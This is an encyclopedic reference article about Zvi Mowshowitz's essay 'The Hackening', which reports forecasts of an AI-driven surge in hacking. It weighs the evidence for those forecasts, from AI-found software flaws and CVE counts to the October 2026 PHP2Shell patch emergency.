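# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Hackening" and the forecast of an AI-driven surge in hacking

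## What the essay says and what it predicts

"The Hackening" is a name for a coming period in which people using AI break into computers so often and so easily that the internet becomes severely hostile. The name reached the public through Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Hackening*, published on 23 October 2026. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which centers on a long weekly roundup of AI news. The essay reports that people were already using the name at a small conference the week before.

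The conference met while software makers were struggling to keep up with repairs. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that since then AI systems have been finding errors in software faster than companies and governments can fix them. By 13 November the year's count of publicly disclosed errors had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the errors that Mythos had found. People at the conference talked about what happens when attackers also have such models and AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one.

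The basic security terms can be explained by comparing a computer to a hotel where a clerk handles guests' written requests according to a rulebook. Suppose an error in the rulebook makes the clerk obey a form filled in a certain odd way as if it were an order from the manager. The error is a flaw, or "vulnerability", and a form that takes advantage of it is an exploit. A patch is a corrected page from the rulebook's publisher, and it protects only the hotels that paste it in. A stranger who can mail such a form from another city and have the staff obey has remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on someone else's computer over a network. If the stranger's orders carry the manager's full authority, the hotel is "rooted", after "root", the name of the all-powerful account on many computer systems. Just as a guest who calls the front desk to ask if all is well may get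 an answer the intruder dictated, the owner of a rooted device cannot trust what it reports about itself.

### How the essay is built

Mowshowitz's own argument takes up four short paragraphs at the top. The essay then quotes other people, mostly from posts on the social network X, with a line or two of comment between quotations. The first quotations are about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Developers released patches for the flaws two days before the essay appeared. The quotations come from the foundation that looks after PHP, a man who shipped the fix ahead of schedule and apologised for the trouble, and the founder of the Internet Archive, whose staff had spent the night getting the site back up.

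The forecast fills only a couple of sentences, in which Mowshowitz repeats what others said. The posts below it document a single emergency, which became public only after the conference. They are good evidence of what a bad week is like for the people doing the repairs, but much weaker evidence that a far worse year is coming. In the opening, Mowshowitz gives no reasons for the range of 6 to 12 months.

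### Who claimed what

According to Mowshowitz, "many" people at the conference predicted that within 6 to 12 months advanced AIs and AI agents would make the internet "a severely hostile place". "Some" worried that matters *could* get bad enough for people to assume that any phone connected to the internet is rooted. "Several people" urged individuals to make general crisis preparations in case supply lines, power, water or the internet itself failed. The claims are more hedged as the outcomes become more severe, with the failures of power and water mentioned only as something to prepare for.

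Mowshowitz doesn't present any of this as his own forecast in the opening. He makes milder claims in his own voice, writing that "it did not take long for things to escalate" and that basic preparation is an easy precaution and no reason to panic or cancel a trip. A bolder sentence appears later, among the quoted posts: "A lot of websites are going to go down permanently."

It is hard to know how much weight to give the conference. Mowshowitz names neither the conference nor the speakers, and "many" at a small conference might be a dozen people. It was not The Takeoff, the Washington conference he mentions in *AI #194* (2026), which he left for in mid-November. Nobody who wasn't there can check whether the forecasters secure networks for a living or have been right before. People who spend a conference discussing a possible surge in hacking are also probably more worried about it than their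 colleagues who stayed at home.

Some named forecasters expect something similar to the conference forecast, though with a looser deadline and without the rooted phones. In March 2026 Otto, in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (2026), interviewed Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and Morgan Adamski. They described AI finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, exploits arriving more quickly, and most organisations being unprepared.

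### The dates

The essay appeared on a Friday, so "last week" means 12 to 18 October 2026. Six months from then is mid-April 2027 and twelve months is mid-October 2027. The phrase "within 6-12 months" could mean that the change will arrive between April and October 2027, or that it will arrive at any time before a deadline that different people put at different points in that range. If the internet became severely hostile in January 2027, the change would be earlier than forecast on the first reading, but the forecast would be correct on the second. On both readings, the forecast fails if the internet has not become worse by mid-October 2027. In early December 2026 the forecast was about seven weeks old, so events could not yet have refuted it, though they could already have borne it out early.

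The forecast from the security leaders Otto interviewed runs to March 2028, so it could prove right even if the conference's proves wrong. Hendrix and Faler cite a mid-November press report in which Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, expected a "vulnerability tsunami" sooner, in "just a few months", with too little time to patch critical infrastructure. But they also cite Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who thought in early November that the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked. If that holds beyond Linux, the conference forecast gets weaker, because attackers would have fewer and fewer old errors to exploit.

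The essay includes the forecast with the shortest timeline. Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that it "feels like March 1, 2020 for Cyber" and asked whether "internet lockdowns" might follow in a couple of months. Taken literally, that means around the end of December 2026, well before the conference's window opens. But Achiam was asking a question, and it is not obvious what an internet lockdown would be; dozens of sites had gone offline that week to wait for a patch. On 30 November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) again compared the moment to early 2020, with a few cruise ships in quarantine and confirmed cases in the hundreds. That is no later in the pandemic than the date Achiam had chosen nearly six weeks before, whereas in 2020 much of the world went into lockdown in the six weeks after 1 March. The analogy expresses a sense of being early and does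 not provide a timetable.

### What would count for or against

The term "severely hostile" doesn't specify how to measure hostility, and the internet was already hostile. *The Hackening Has Begun* (Kedrosky, 2026) gives the example of the Port of Los Angeles, which recently reported more attacks per month than it saw in entire years before 2020. But a failed attack does the port little harm, and a test that counted attempts would confirm the forecast almost regardless of what happened.

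Counts of newly found flaws measure discoveries, and successful attacks may not have risen at the same rate, as The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) cautions. Kedrosky reports that 5.2% of all critical flaws ever disclosed came out in October 2026, with a week of the month still to go, and that roughly half of all critical flaws ever found date from 2026. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), quotes a commenter's lower figure of 3% in a month. Neither figure marks October as a turning point, because half of the total in under ten months works out at about 5% a month.

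*Black October* (Scribner 2026) offers a better measure, which is how far the damage reaches into the real world, as when an earlier attack briefly disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. On that measure, the forecast would gain support if by October 2027 organisations that patch promptly were still routinely losing data and service, or if banks and public agencies had withdrawn services from the open internet for weeks at a time. It would lose support if people were banking and shopping online much as they did in 2026 and losses to intruders were still on their old trend. Many outcomes lie between these, and Mowshowitz's report of the forecast sets no threshold, so anyone who wanted to bet on it would first have to choose one.

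The forecast also specifies that AI will drive the surge, which makes it harder to score. Google's threat analysts have reported an attacker whose AI system found and exploited flaws with no human in the loop, a case that Croucher describes in *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI*. This is the right kind of evidence on cause, but one operator who seems to have targeted French websites is weak evidence on scale. AI can also lead to outages without any attack. Hendrix and Faler list failures in mid-November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple, and link them to the rush to patch. In *AI #195* (2026) Mowshowitz noted that most of that week's incidents came with assurances that AI had overloaded a system or a hurried patch had crashed it, and that no cyberattack was involved. He added dryly, "All good." A fair scorer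 would leave out outages that defenders cause themselves, because these are harms from AI but not attacks. However, the victim is often the only one who knows the cause, and may prefer the innocent explanation.

The fear about phones is harder still to test. "Assume any phone connected to the internet is rooted" is a rule of conduct that could be sensible even if attackers controlled only one phone in a hundred. The clearest evidence for the fear would be mass compromise of fully updated phones, or a phone maker or national security agency telling people to assume their phones are compromised. If phone break-ins remained rare and aimed at chosen targets through October 2027, that would count against the fear, but only somewhat, because owners can't report break-ins they don't notice, and because some people claimed only that things "could" come to this.

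Advice to store water and food cannot turn out false in the way a prediction can. A year without an outage would not show that the advice was foolish, just as a year without a fire does not show that fire insurance was. Observers can test the belief behind the advice, that a serious interruption is likely enough to justify the cost. A day or more without power or water across a whole region would be strong evidence for that belief, and the cause hardly matters. A botched patch that stops the pumps leaves a household without water just as an attack would, so it supports storing supplies even though it should not count as evidence of a hostile internet.

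Mowshowitz's claim that things escalated is about the past, and it is correct for discoveries and emergency repairs. Major damage came later. In *AI #192* (2026), six days after the essay, he wrote that red teamers and white hats, who break into systems to make them safer, had carried out most of the important hacks so far. He said there had been no major damage, but called this "borrowed time". The next week's roundup, *AI #193* (2026), reported a theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance under the heading "The Hackening"; Nanos and colleagues put the loss at $6.34 billion. That is major damage, but it supports a forecast about AI only if AI helped carry out the theft, which the size of the loss doesn't show.

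Mowshowitz predicts that websites will "go down permanently" but doesn't say how many or by when. Small sites close every year for lack of money or interest, so testing the prediction would require counting the owners who closed their sites and gave security as the reason. The closures in the essay are temporary. The message board 4chan went read-only to wait for the patch, and the Internet Archive was back within a day.

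The forecast could fail any of these tests because defenders responded well. Mowshowitz compares the PHP emergency to Y2K, the fault in how computers stored dates that programmers spent years fixing before January 2000. He thinks little went wrong on the day because people had done that work. If defenders do as well in 2027, the prediction of a hostile internet will fail even though the danger was real. A strict scorer should still mark it wrong, because the forecast as he reports it has no condition such as "unless defenders respond", though the warning may have been worth giving anyway.

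### The name and its rivals

At the conference, "the Hackening" meant a future event. Mowshowitz's essay began to treat it as present, with the first heading "And So It Begins". A day later, Kedrosky linked to the essay and redefined the Hackening as "a period of radical technological instability" that "we are entering". By 1 November the security writer Daniel Miessler, in *The Post-AI Security Floor* (2026), was giving advice for use "as we all go through *The Hackening* together", and by 5 November Mowshowitz's weekly roundup had a regular section with that title. Names often change meaning as they spread, but this change weakens the forecast, because if the Hackening is whatever has been going on since October, it has arrived by definition and no later observation can count against it.

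On 28 October, the economist Paul Krugman brought the name to a much larger readership in *Hack Apocalypse Now* (2026), crediting Mowshowitz. Krugman wrote of a "strong possibility" that AI would make the internet as we know it unusable within months. That is a much stronger claim than Mowshowitz's report of a hostile internet, which people could still use with care. Later in the essay, Krugman makes a milder prediction. He expects much of the open web to give way to something like gated communities, which outsiders can enter only after tiresome checks. This prediction is easier to check, because people could measure the move from open to gated sites in October 2027. He also expects the change to lose part of the roughly 10% that he thinks the open internet added to GDP, but he does not show the calculation.

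Rival names were plentiful. Hendrix and Faler had counted 25 by 18 November, and "The Hackening" is not among their entries for October, which suggests that it had caught on in newsletters more than in the security trade. The names also cover different things:

| Name | An early dated use | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnpocalypse | Security insiders, before April 2026 | The flood of newly found flaws |
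| Bugmageddon | *The Wall Street Journal*, 13 April | The same flood |
| Patchmageddon | Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, 22 July | The load of patches that follows |
| Breachpocalypse | Cisco's Talos security group, 15 October | A feared wave of actual break-ins |
| Black October | Scribner, 22 October | One month's run of incidents |
| The Hackening | Mowshowitz, 23 October | A hostile internet, first as a forecast and then as a present condition |

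"Bugmageddon" and similar terms describe something that had clearly happened by the autumn, so the people using them were not making a forecast. "Black October" refers to a narrower period, but people used it more loosely than the name suggests. The Daily Dot found that people on one popular forum thread were grouping together very different incidents from very different dates, including tampering with a backup program's update servers that lasted from April to July. Scribner reported that security professionals were using the phrase, but added that many organisations had so far avoided massive real-world harm.

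The term most similar to "the Hackening" is "hackpocalypse". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use it in *AISN #84*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, for a potential event in which AI-assisted hackers "wreak havoc and even take out large parts of the internet". This is also a forecast, but it is slightly better defined, because observers could agree on whether large parts of the internet had gone offline.

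Some officials want people to stop using such words. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argued in August that a serious threat is harder to act on when it has a non-serious name and people talk about it as if it were unsolvable. Her objection to non-serious names clearly applies to "The Hackening", but her objection to hopelessness applies less to Mowshowitz, who advises readers to pick the "low hanging security fruit out there".

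## How AI finds flaws in old software

The forecast depends on a supply of flaws, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its searches. The researchers put a program and its source code (the text that programmers write) on a machine cut off from the internet, then gave the model a short instruction that amounts to "please find a security flaw". The model reads the code and guesses where it might go wrong. It runs the program to test the guess, revises it and tries again. It finishes by either reporting nothing or writing up the flaw with a demonstration that triggers it.

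Many copies of the model can search at once, but without direction they would keep finding the same flaws. The team therefore gave each copy a different file, starting with those the model had rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, as most likely to contain an interesting flaw. Another copy then read every report and discarded any whose flaw was not real or not worth attention, such as one that would affect one user in a million. Human contractors checked the most severe findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

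Language models sometimes make things up, so the demonstration matters. Most of the flaws in the report are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. A standard checking tool detects these errors while the program runs, so it won't confirm a false claim. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 flaws that an earlier model had found this way, and all were real. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm. For example, checking whether a program lets the wrong person log in requires knowing who is supposed to have access.

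A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the worst flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the average cost per finding, several hundred dollars, is a fairer measure.

### Why old code yields so much

The worst OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let a stranger crash a machine over the network. It came from two mistakes in the same routine that were dangerous only in combination. One was normally harmless and the other looked impossible to trigger, so a reviewer who considered either alone had good reason to move on.

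FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service, had a 16-year-old flaw. People had tested FFmpeg heavily by "fuzzing", which means feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Random files almost never contain the unusual arrangement that triggers the flaw, but a reader of the code can work it out. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a flaw only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Years of use are therefore weaker evidence that old code is safe than they seem, because the code around it keeps changing. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit and did not rate it critical.

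Much of the oldest code is also written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves, and many products share that code. The encryption library wolfSSL runs on billions of devices, and Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. An error in such a library is passed on to everything built on it, so both attackers and defenders have good reason to look for flaws there.

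Mozilla said the model had found no bugs in Firefox that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But elite researchers are few, and they had never read most code line by line.

Writing exploits also used to take scarce skill, and maintainers relied on that when deciding which bugs could wait. To test how far this had changed, Carlini and colleagues had AI models write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Similarly, Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers noticed the PHP bugs in 2024 and left them unfixed because they seemed unexploitable, until another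 team working with AI built exploits in 2026. Maintainers can no longer assume that such bugs will go unexploited, so they need to re-examine any they shelved for that reason.

### What the searches of 2026 found

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, but not to the public. Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair important software before others had equally capable models. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

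The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic withheld most details so that attackers could not use them, so outsiders could not check the total.

Firefox provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that searches with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and searches with an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla's engineers may also have become better at running such searches in between, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

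Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and posts the results on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629 flaws, about one for every eight reports.

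The 94% figure is somewhat inflated. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The total number of reports fell between October and November, after Anthropic found that many described flaws it had already reported.

It is less certain how serious the flaws are. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and gave 62% of them a high or critical rating too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers, for findings that had both. The model rated 91.5% of these high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but the comparison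 uses Anthropic's own records. Maintainers may be inclined to play down errors in their own code, but they usually know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty part, and a flaw isn't very serious if no one can reach it.

Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five flaws to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data across the internet. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and only one was a real flaw. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already called the data "fishy" while welcoming the number of finds. These are good reasons to distrust the exact totals, but not to doubt that the searches work, and Garrity does not doubt it either. Even if only half of the reported flaws were as serious as the model rated them, maintainers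 would still face well over a thousand serious ones from this one programme.

OpenAI started a similar programme for trusted partners in May. By November its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of Linux and built 948 working exploits that raise a user's level of control. Google, also a Glasswing partner, fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June. In the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, 何 (2026) attributes the record to the spread of AI tools through the browser industry but does not say how many of the 429 flaws AI found.

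### What the catalogue shows

Software makers and researchers publish known flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. Kedrosky claims that 5.2% of all critical flaws ever reported in this catalogue came out in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks AI progress, can be used to check this claim. It lists 22,878 critical entries from January 2020 to the end of October 2026. Of these, 1,609 are from that October, or 7.0%, which is higher than Kedrosky's figure.

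But "ever" includes the years before 2020, and Epoch AI's early records are incomplete. Nearly two thirds of its entries for 2020 have no severity score, so critical flaws among them do not count as critical. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, uses fuller scoring and finds 2,510 critical flaws in 2020, where Epoch AI has 471. Substituting the company's numbers for the early years gives a rough correction:

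| Critical flaws counted | Total to October 2026 | Share from October 2026 | Share from January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2020 | 22,878 | 7.0% | 43% |
| The same, with ProjectDiscovery's counts for 2020 to 2022 | 28,462 | 5.7% | 35% |
| The same, plus ProjectDiscovery's counts for 2018 and 2019 | 33,453 | 4.8% | 30% |

Mixing two scoring methods is crude, and adding the years before 2018 would lower the shares further. Kedrosky also used other trackers and wrote a week before the month ended. Even so, 5.2% is about right. The accompanying claim that roughly half of all critical flaws ever found date from 2026 looks too high on every row of the table.

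Epoch AI's count of critical flaws fell from 1,814 in August to 1,439 in November, while entries of all severities rose from 12,252 to 17,223 over the same period. Some of the decline may disappear as more entries are scored, because 1,493 of the November entries had no severity score yet.

The CVE catalogue grew faster than professional forecasters expected. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, jgamblin (2026) raised the forecast for the year from 43,757 entries to 65,632 and predicted 5,784 for October. The catalogue passed the revised total in September and received 17,001 entries in October.

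A CVE marks a flaw's publication, which may come months after its discovery, and the rules for publishing keep changing. Part of the growth jgamblin saw came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, adding old flaws to the records. Mozilla used to put many of the memory errors it found itself into one entry, but it now publishes a separate advisory for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). That raises the count without any change in the browser. The count also omits some flaws, because companies do not have to publish those they discover in their own products. The 5,087 reports from Anthropic's open-source search had produced only 230 CVEs by November, a tiny part of the year's total.

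Changes in bookkeeping cannot explain the whole increase, though. Epoch AI (2026) also did a separate count for 21 large, established publishers, to avoid low-quality submissions. Together they published about 2,500 high- or critical-severity flaws in July, roughly five times their monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cautions that some of the jump may come from greater interest in looking for flaws rather than better tools.

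More recorded flaws do not necessarily mean more risk, as APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also stresses. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to consider which flaws attackers are using and which of their own machines are exposed, as well as severity scores.

Google's threat analysts found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record. That is about one in 400 of the flaws Epoch AI counted for the same months. As of August, attackers were not known to have used the rest. But exploitation was growing almost as fast as discovery. The monthly rate of exploited flaws was about two thirds higher than in 2025, and the monthly rate of new entries was about four fifths higher. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, a SecurityWeek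 article on the same research, adds that flaws found by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution.

### Whether discovery favours defenders

Optimists think AI searches will eventually leave attackers with few flaws to find. According to The Next Web, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, has said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzing, but warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud executive deSouza (2026) likewise predicts software that is harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk". Nanos and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that in cybersecurity "the cure has been worse than the disease"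 so far, and that the laboratories are "selling the vaccine" for a problem they created. Neither side is disinterested, since Nanos and colleagues' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the laboratories' revenue, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite view.

The optimists' case depends on software having few flaws left to find. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 20 at random. Each flaw the attackers find has a 20% chance of being among the defenders' 20, so the two sides share about 4, and attackers are left with about 16 that nobody is fixing. If the program contains only 25 flaws, that chance rises to 80%, so the sides share about 16 and attackers are left with about 4. In general, if there are N flaws and each side finds k, they share about k²/N, so the same amount of work protects users much better when few flaws remain.

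The formula can also estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. If two independent searches each find 20 flaws and have 4 in common, the program probably contains about 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. For software, the best evidence would be lists of flaws from two groups that searched separately, but attackers do not publish theirs.

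The available evidence on how often different searchers find the same flaws is indirect. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone else had patched before Anthropic reported them, compared with 202 that the ledger listed as fixed. This small overlap suggests a large pool of flaws, but the count leaves out flaws that others had found and not yet fixed. Searches are also not random. People who point similar models at the same popular files tend to find the same flaws, which makes the pool look smaller than it is. That overlap helps defenders, provided that attackers use similar models on the same software.

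Firefox is probably the closest thing to a test case. After Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws from Mythos Preview, OpenAI's model found another 81. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167, including 108 of high severity and none that were critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). So six months of intense searching had not found every flaw, although the absence of critical ones is encouraging. It is hard to read a trend from these numbers, because the 167 include flaws from every source, Mozilla now counts each bug separately, and it has released new versions more often since September.

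The flaws are also hard to call "finite" because the number that can be found depends on who is looking. Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox, and soon afterwards Mythos Preview led to 271. Defenders could find every flaw that today's models can find and still have to start again when better models arrive. They would be in a good position only if they got the better models first and had time to use them, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

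The fall in critical entries after August and Linus Torvalds's suspicion that the surge of patches had peaked are consistent with a shrinking pool of undiscovered flaws, but the size of that pool most likely varies between programs. A browser being searched by paid engineers and several AI companies may be approaching the example with 25 flaws, while software that few defenders have examined is probably closer to the one with 100.

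New code can refill any of these pools. If programmers add flaws as fast as defenders remove them, the searching never ends. Miller (2026), in *AI is changing cybersecurity in quick and terrifying ways*, argues that the spread of AI has created new flaws, which other AI then exploits. Anthropic expects models to prevent flaws by catching them before developers release the code. Both could be right. If AI halved the number of flaws per line but led people to write three times as much code, they would produce 50% more flaws. CVEs do not record whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code, so we can't use the catalogue to tell which effect is larger. The refilling is the weakest point in the optimists' case, mostly because so little is known about it.

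### The work of fixing

Attackers can still use a flaw that defenders know about until somebody fixes it, which the example with 25 flaws ignored. Suppose that maintainers fix only one in eight reported flaws, as in Anthropic's open-source figures. Of the 16 flaws that both sides know about, 2 are then fixed, and attackers keep 18 of their 20 instead of 4. In the larger pool they would keep between 19 and 20, so the size of the pool hardly matters at that rate of repair.

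The share of reported flaws that have been patched should rise above one in eight, because many of the reports are recent and maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public. But in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about one in seven, so they show no sign yet of catching up.

Fixing flaws is slow because people do most of the work. For each report, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could reach it, check whether somebody has already reported it, write a fix and test that the fix breaks nothing else. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were also sorting through poor AI-generated reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

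Anthropic says that human review also limits how many flaws it can report. Of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm. Some maintainers ask for this because they learn of flaws sooner, but they then have to weed out the false alarms themselves.

Money makes a large difference in fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox by the time Firefox 150 came out in April. 何 reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic that AI lets engineers repair flaws before attackers use them. Companies that fix their own code can also move fast. Users of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that finds flaws and proposes patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

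The PHP Foundation has far fewer resources than Mozilla. PHP runs some 70% of websites, yet the foundation has one full-time staff member, according to a Reuters headline that Whittaker links to. Whittaker adds that the foundation is getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies do not pay their share for software they rely on. Anthropic has begun working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports. Models can also draft patches, as GPT-6 Cyber did for Firefox, but a maintainer still has to review each one because a bad patch can take websites down.

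## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and the race to patch them

The emergency that takes up much of Mowshowitz's essay began with a bug that PHP's maintainers had noticed two years earlier. PHP is a language for programs that build web pages. When someone posts a comment on a forum, a PHP program on the forum's server stores the comment and sends back an updated page. The server runs several copies of PHP. Each copy reuses the same memory for one visitor after another, so it has to clear one visitor's data before serving the next. PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws that PHP patched on 21 October 2026, came from mistakes in how PHP cleared this data.

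The out-of-memory flaw involved PHP's limit on the memory a request can use. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave a piece of data half built, and PHP would later treat it as finished. In the hotel from the start of this reference, suppose a clerk begins an order form on recycled paper and runs out of ink after the first line. A colleague assumes the form is complete and carries out everything on it, including what an earlier guest wrote further down. A guest who expected this could have written something harmful there.

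The stale-address flaw was a "use after free" error, in which PHP kept using a memory address after the request that owned it had ended. PHP was like a hotel clerk told to follow the instructions on the desk in room 12, who keeps following them after the guest checks out and a stranger moves in.

Either flaw let an attacker run commands on a server without an account or password. Daubois (2026) notes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that these commands would run with the web server program's permissions. That is usually enough to read a site's data and rewrite its pages, but it doesn't by itself give the attacker full control of the machine. PHP's maintainers scored both flaws 9.2 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz used each flaw to run commands on WordPress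 and Drupal, two popular systems for running websites.

The fixed versions are 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12, and all earlier releases in those four series are vulnerable. Older series are probably vulnerable too. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. PHP 5.4 came out in 2012, which fits the essay's remark that the bug was 14 years old. Daubois traces the out-of-memory error back to PHP 5.3, but had not seen anyone demonstrate an exploit on versions that old.

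### A bug without an exploit

People had long known that PHP's memory limit could cause trouble. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, an account by one of the security firms that reported the flaws, starts in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw and thought the exploit too dangerous to publish. In 2020 a user reported that running out of memory could stop PHP from deleting its temporary files, but the report drew little attention. In 2024 outside auditors examined PHP for the first time in years, and a developer fixing one of the problems they found saw the first signs of the out-of-memory flaw. The team discussed a theoretical exploit, but nobody could make it work.

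The maintainers then failed to agree on a repair. One proposal would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock sites offline, and a third required changes to so many third-party add-ons that coordinating them seemed impossible. The team made decisions by consensus and feared shipping the wrong repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". The delay is understandable, though, because each repair would certainly have caused problems, while the danger was still hypothetical.

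AI-assisted research showed that the danger was real. The Foundation had helped scan PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. Calif began an audit on 30 July, under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and did not expect to find anything critical after so many AI-assisted audits by others. But its researchers knew Esser's old work and used it to decide what to ask. Within days they found a way to break into WordPress, and they reported the problem on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and on 24 August Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. Mowshowitz credits the discoveries to people using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

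After seeing a working exploit, the maintainers took ten weeks to settle a question that had been open for two years. Their patch lets PHP finish building a piece of data before it stops a request that has used too much memory. The patch changed 390 files, by Daubois's count, because so much of PHP's code had relied on the old behaviour. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, told Barnes (2026) in the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that missing even one place in the code would have meant another release.

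The patch also had to reach servers. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from other suppliers, such as the makers of the Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat operating systems, and each of these had to prepare its own corrected version. The PHP team helped produce fixes for some versions it no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts. Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic wrote rules to block the expected attacks, which would protect some sites whose owners were slow to patch. Close to 100 vendors took part under an embargo, an agreement that they would all keep quiet until the patch was ready for everybody.

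### How the secret got out

The patch was due for release on 22 October. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, gives the times of the first leaks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, covers the patch's early release. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports the earliest attacks. OffSeq and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded what reached their honeypots, decoy servers that security companies put online to attract attackers.

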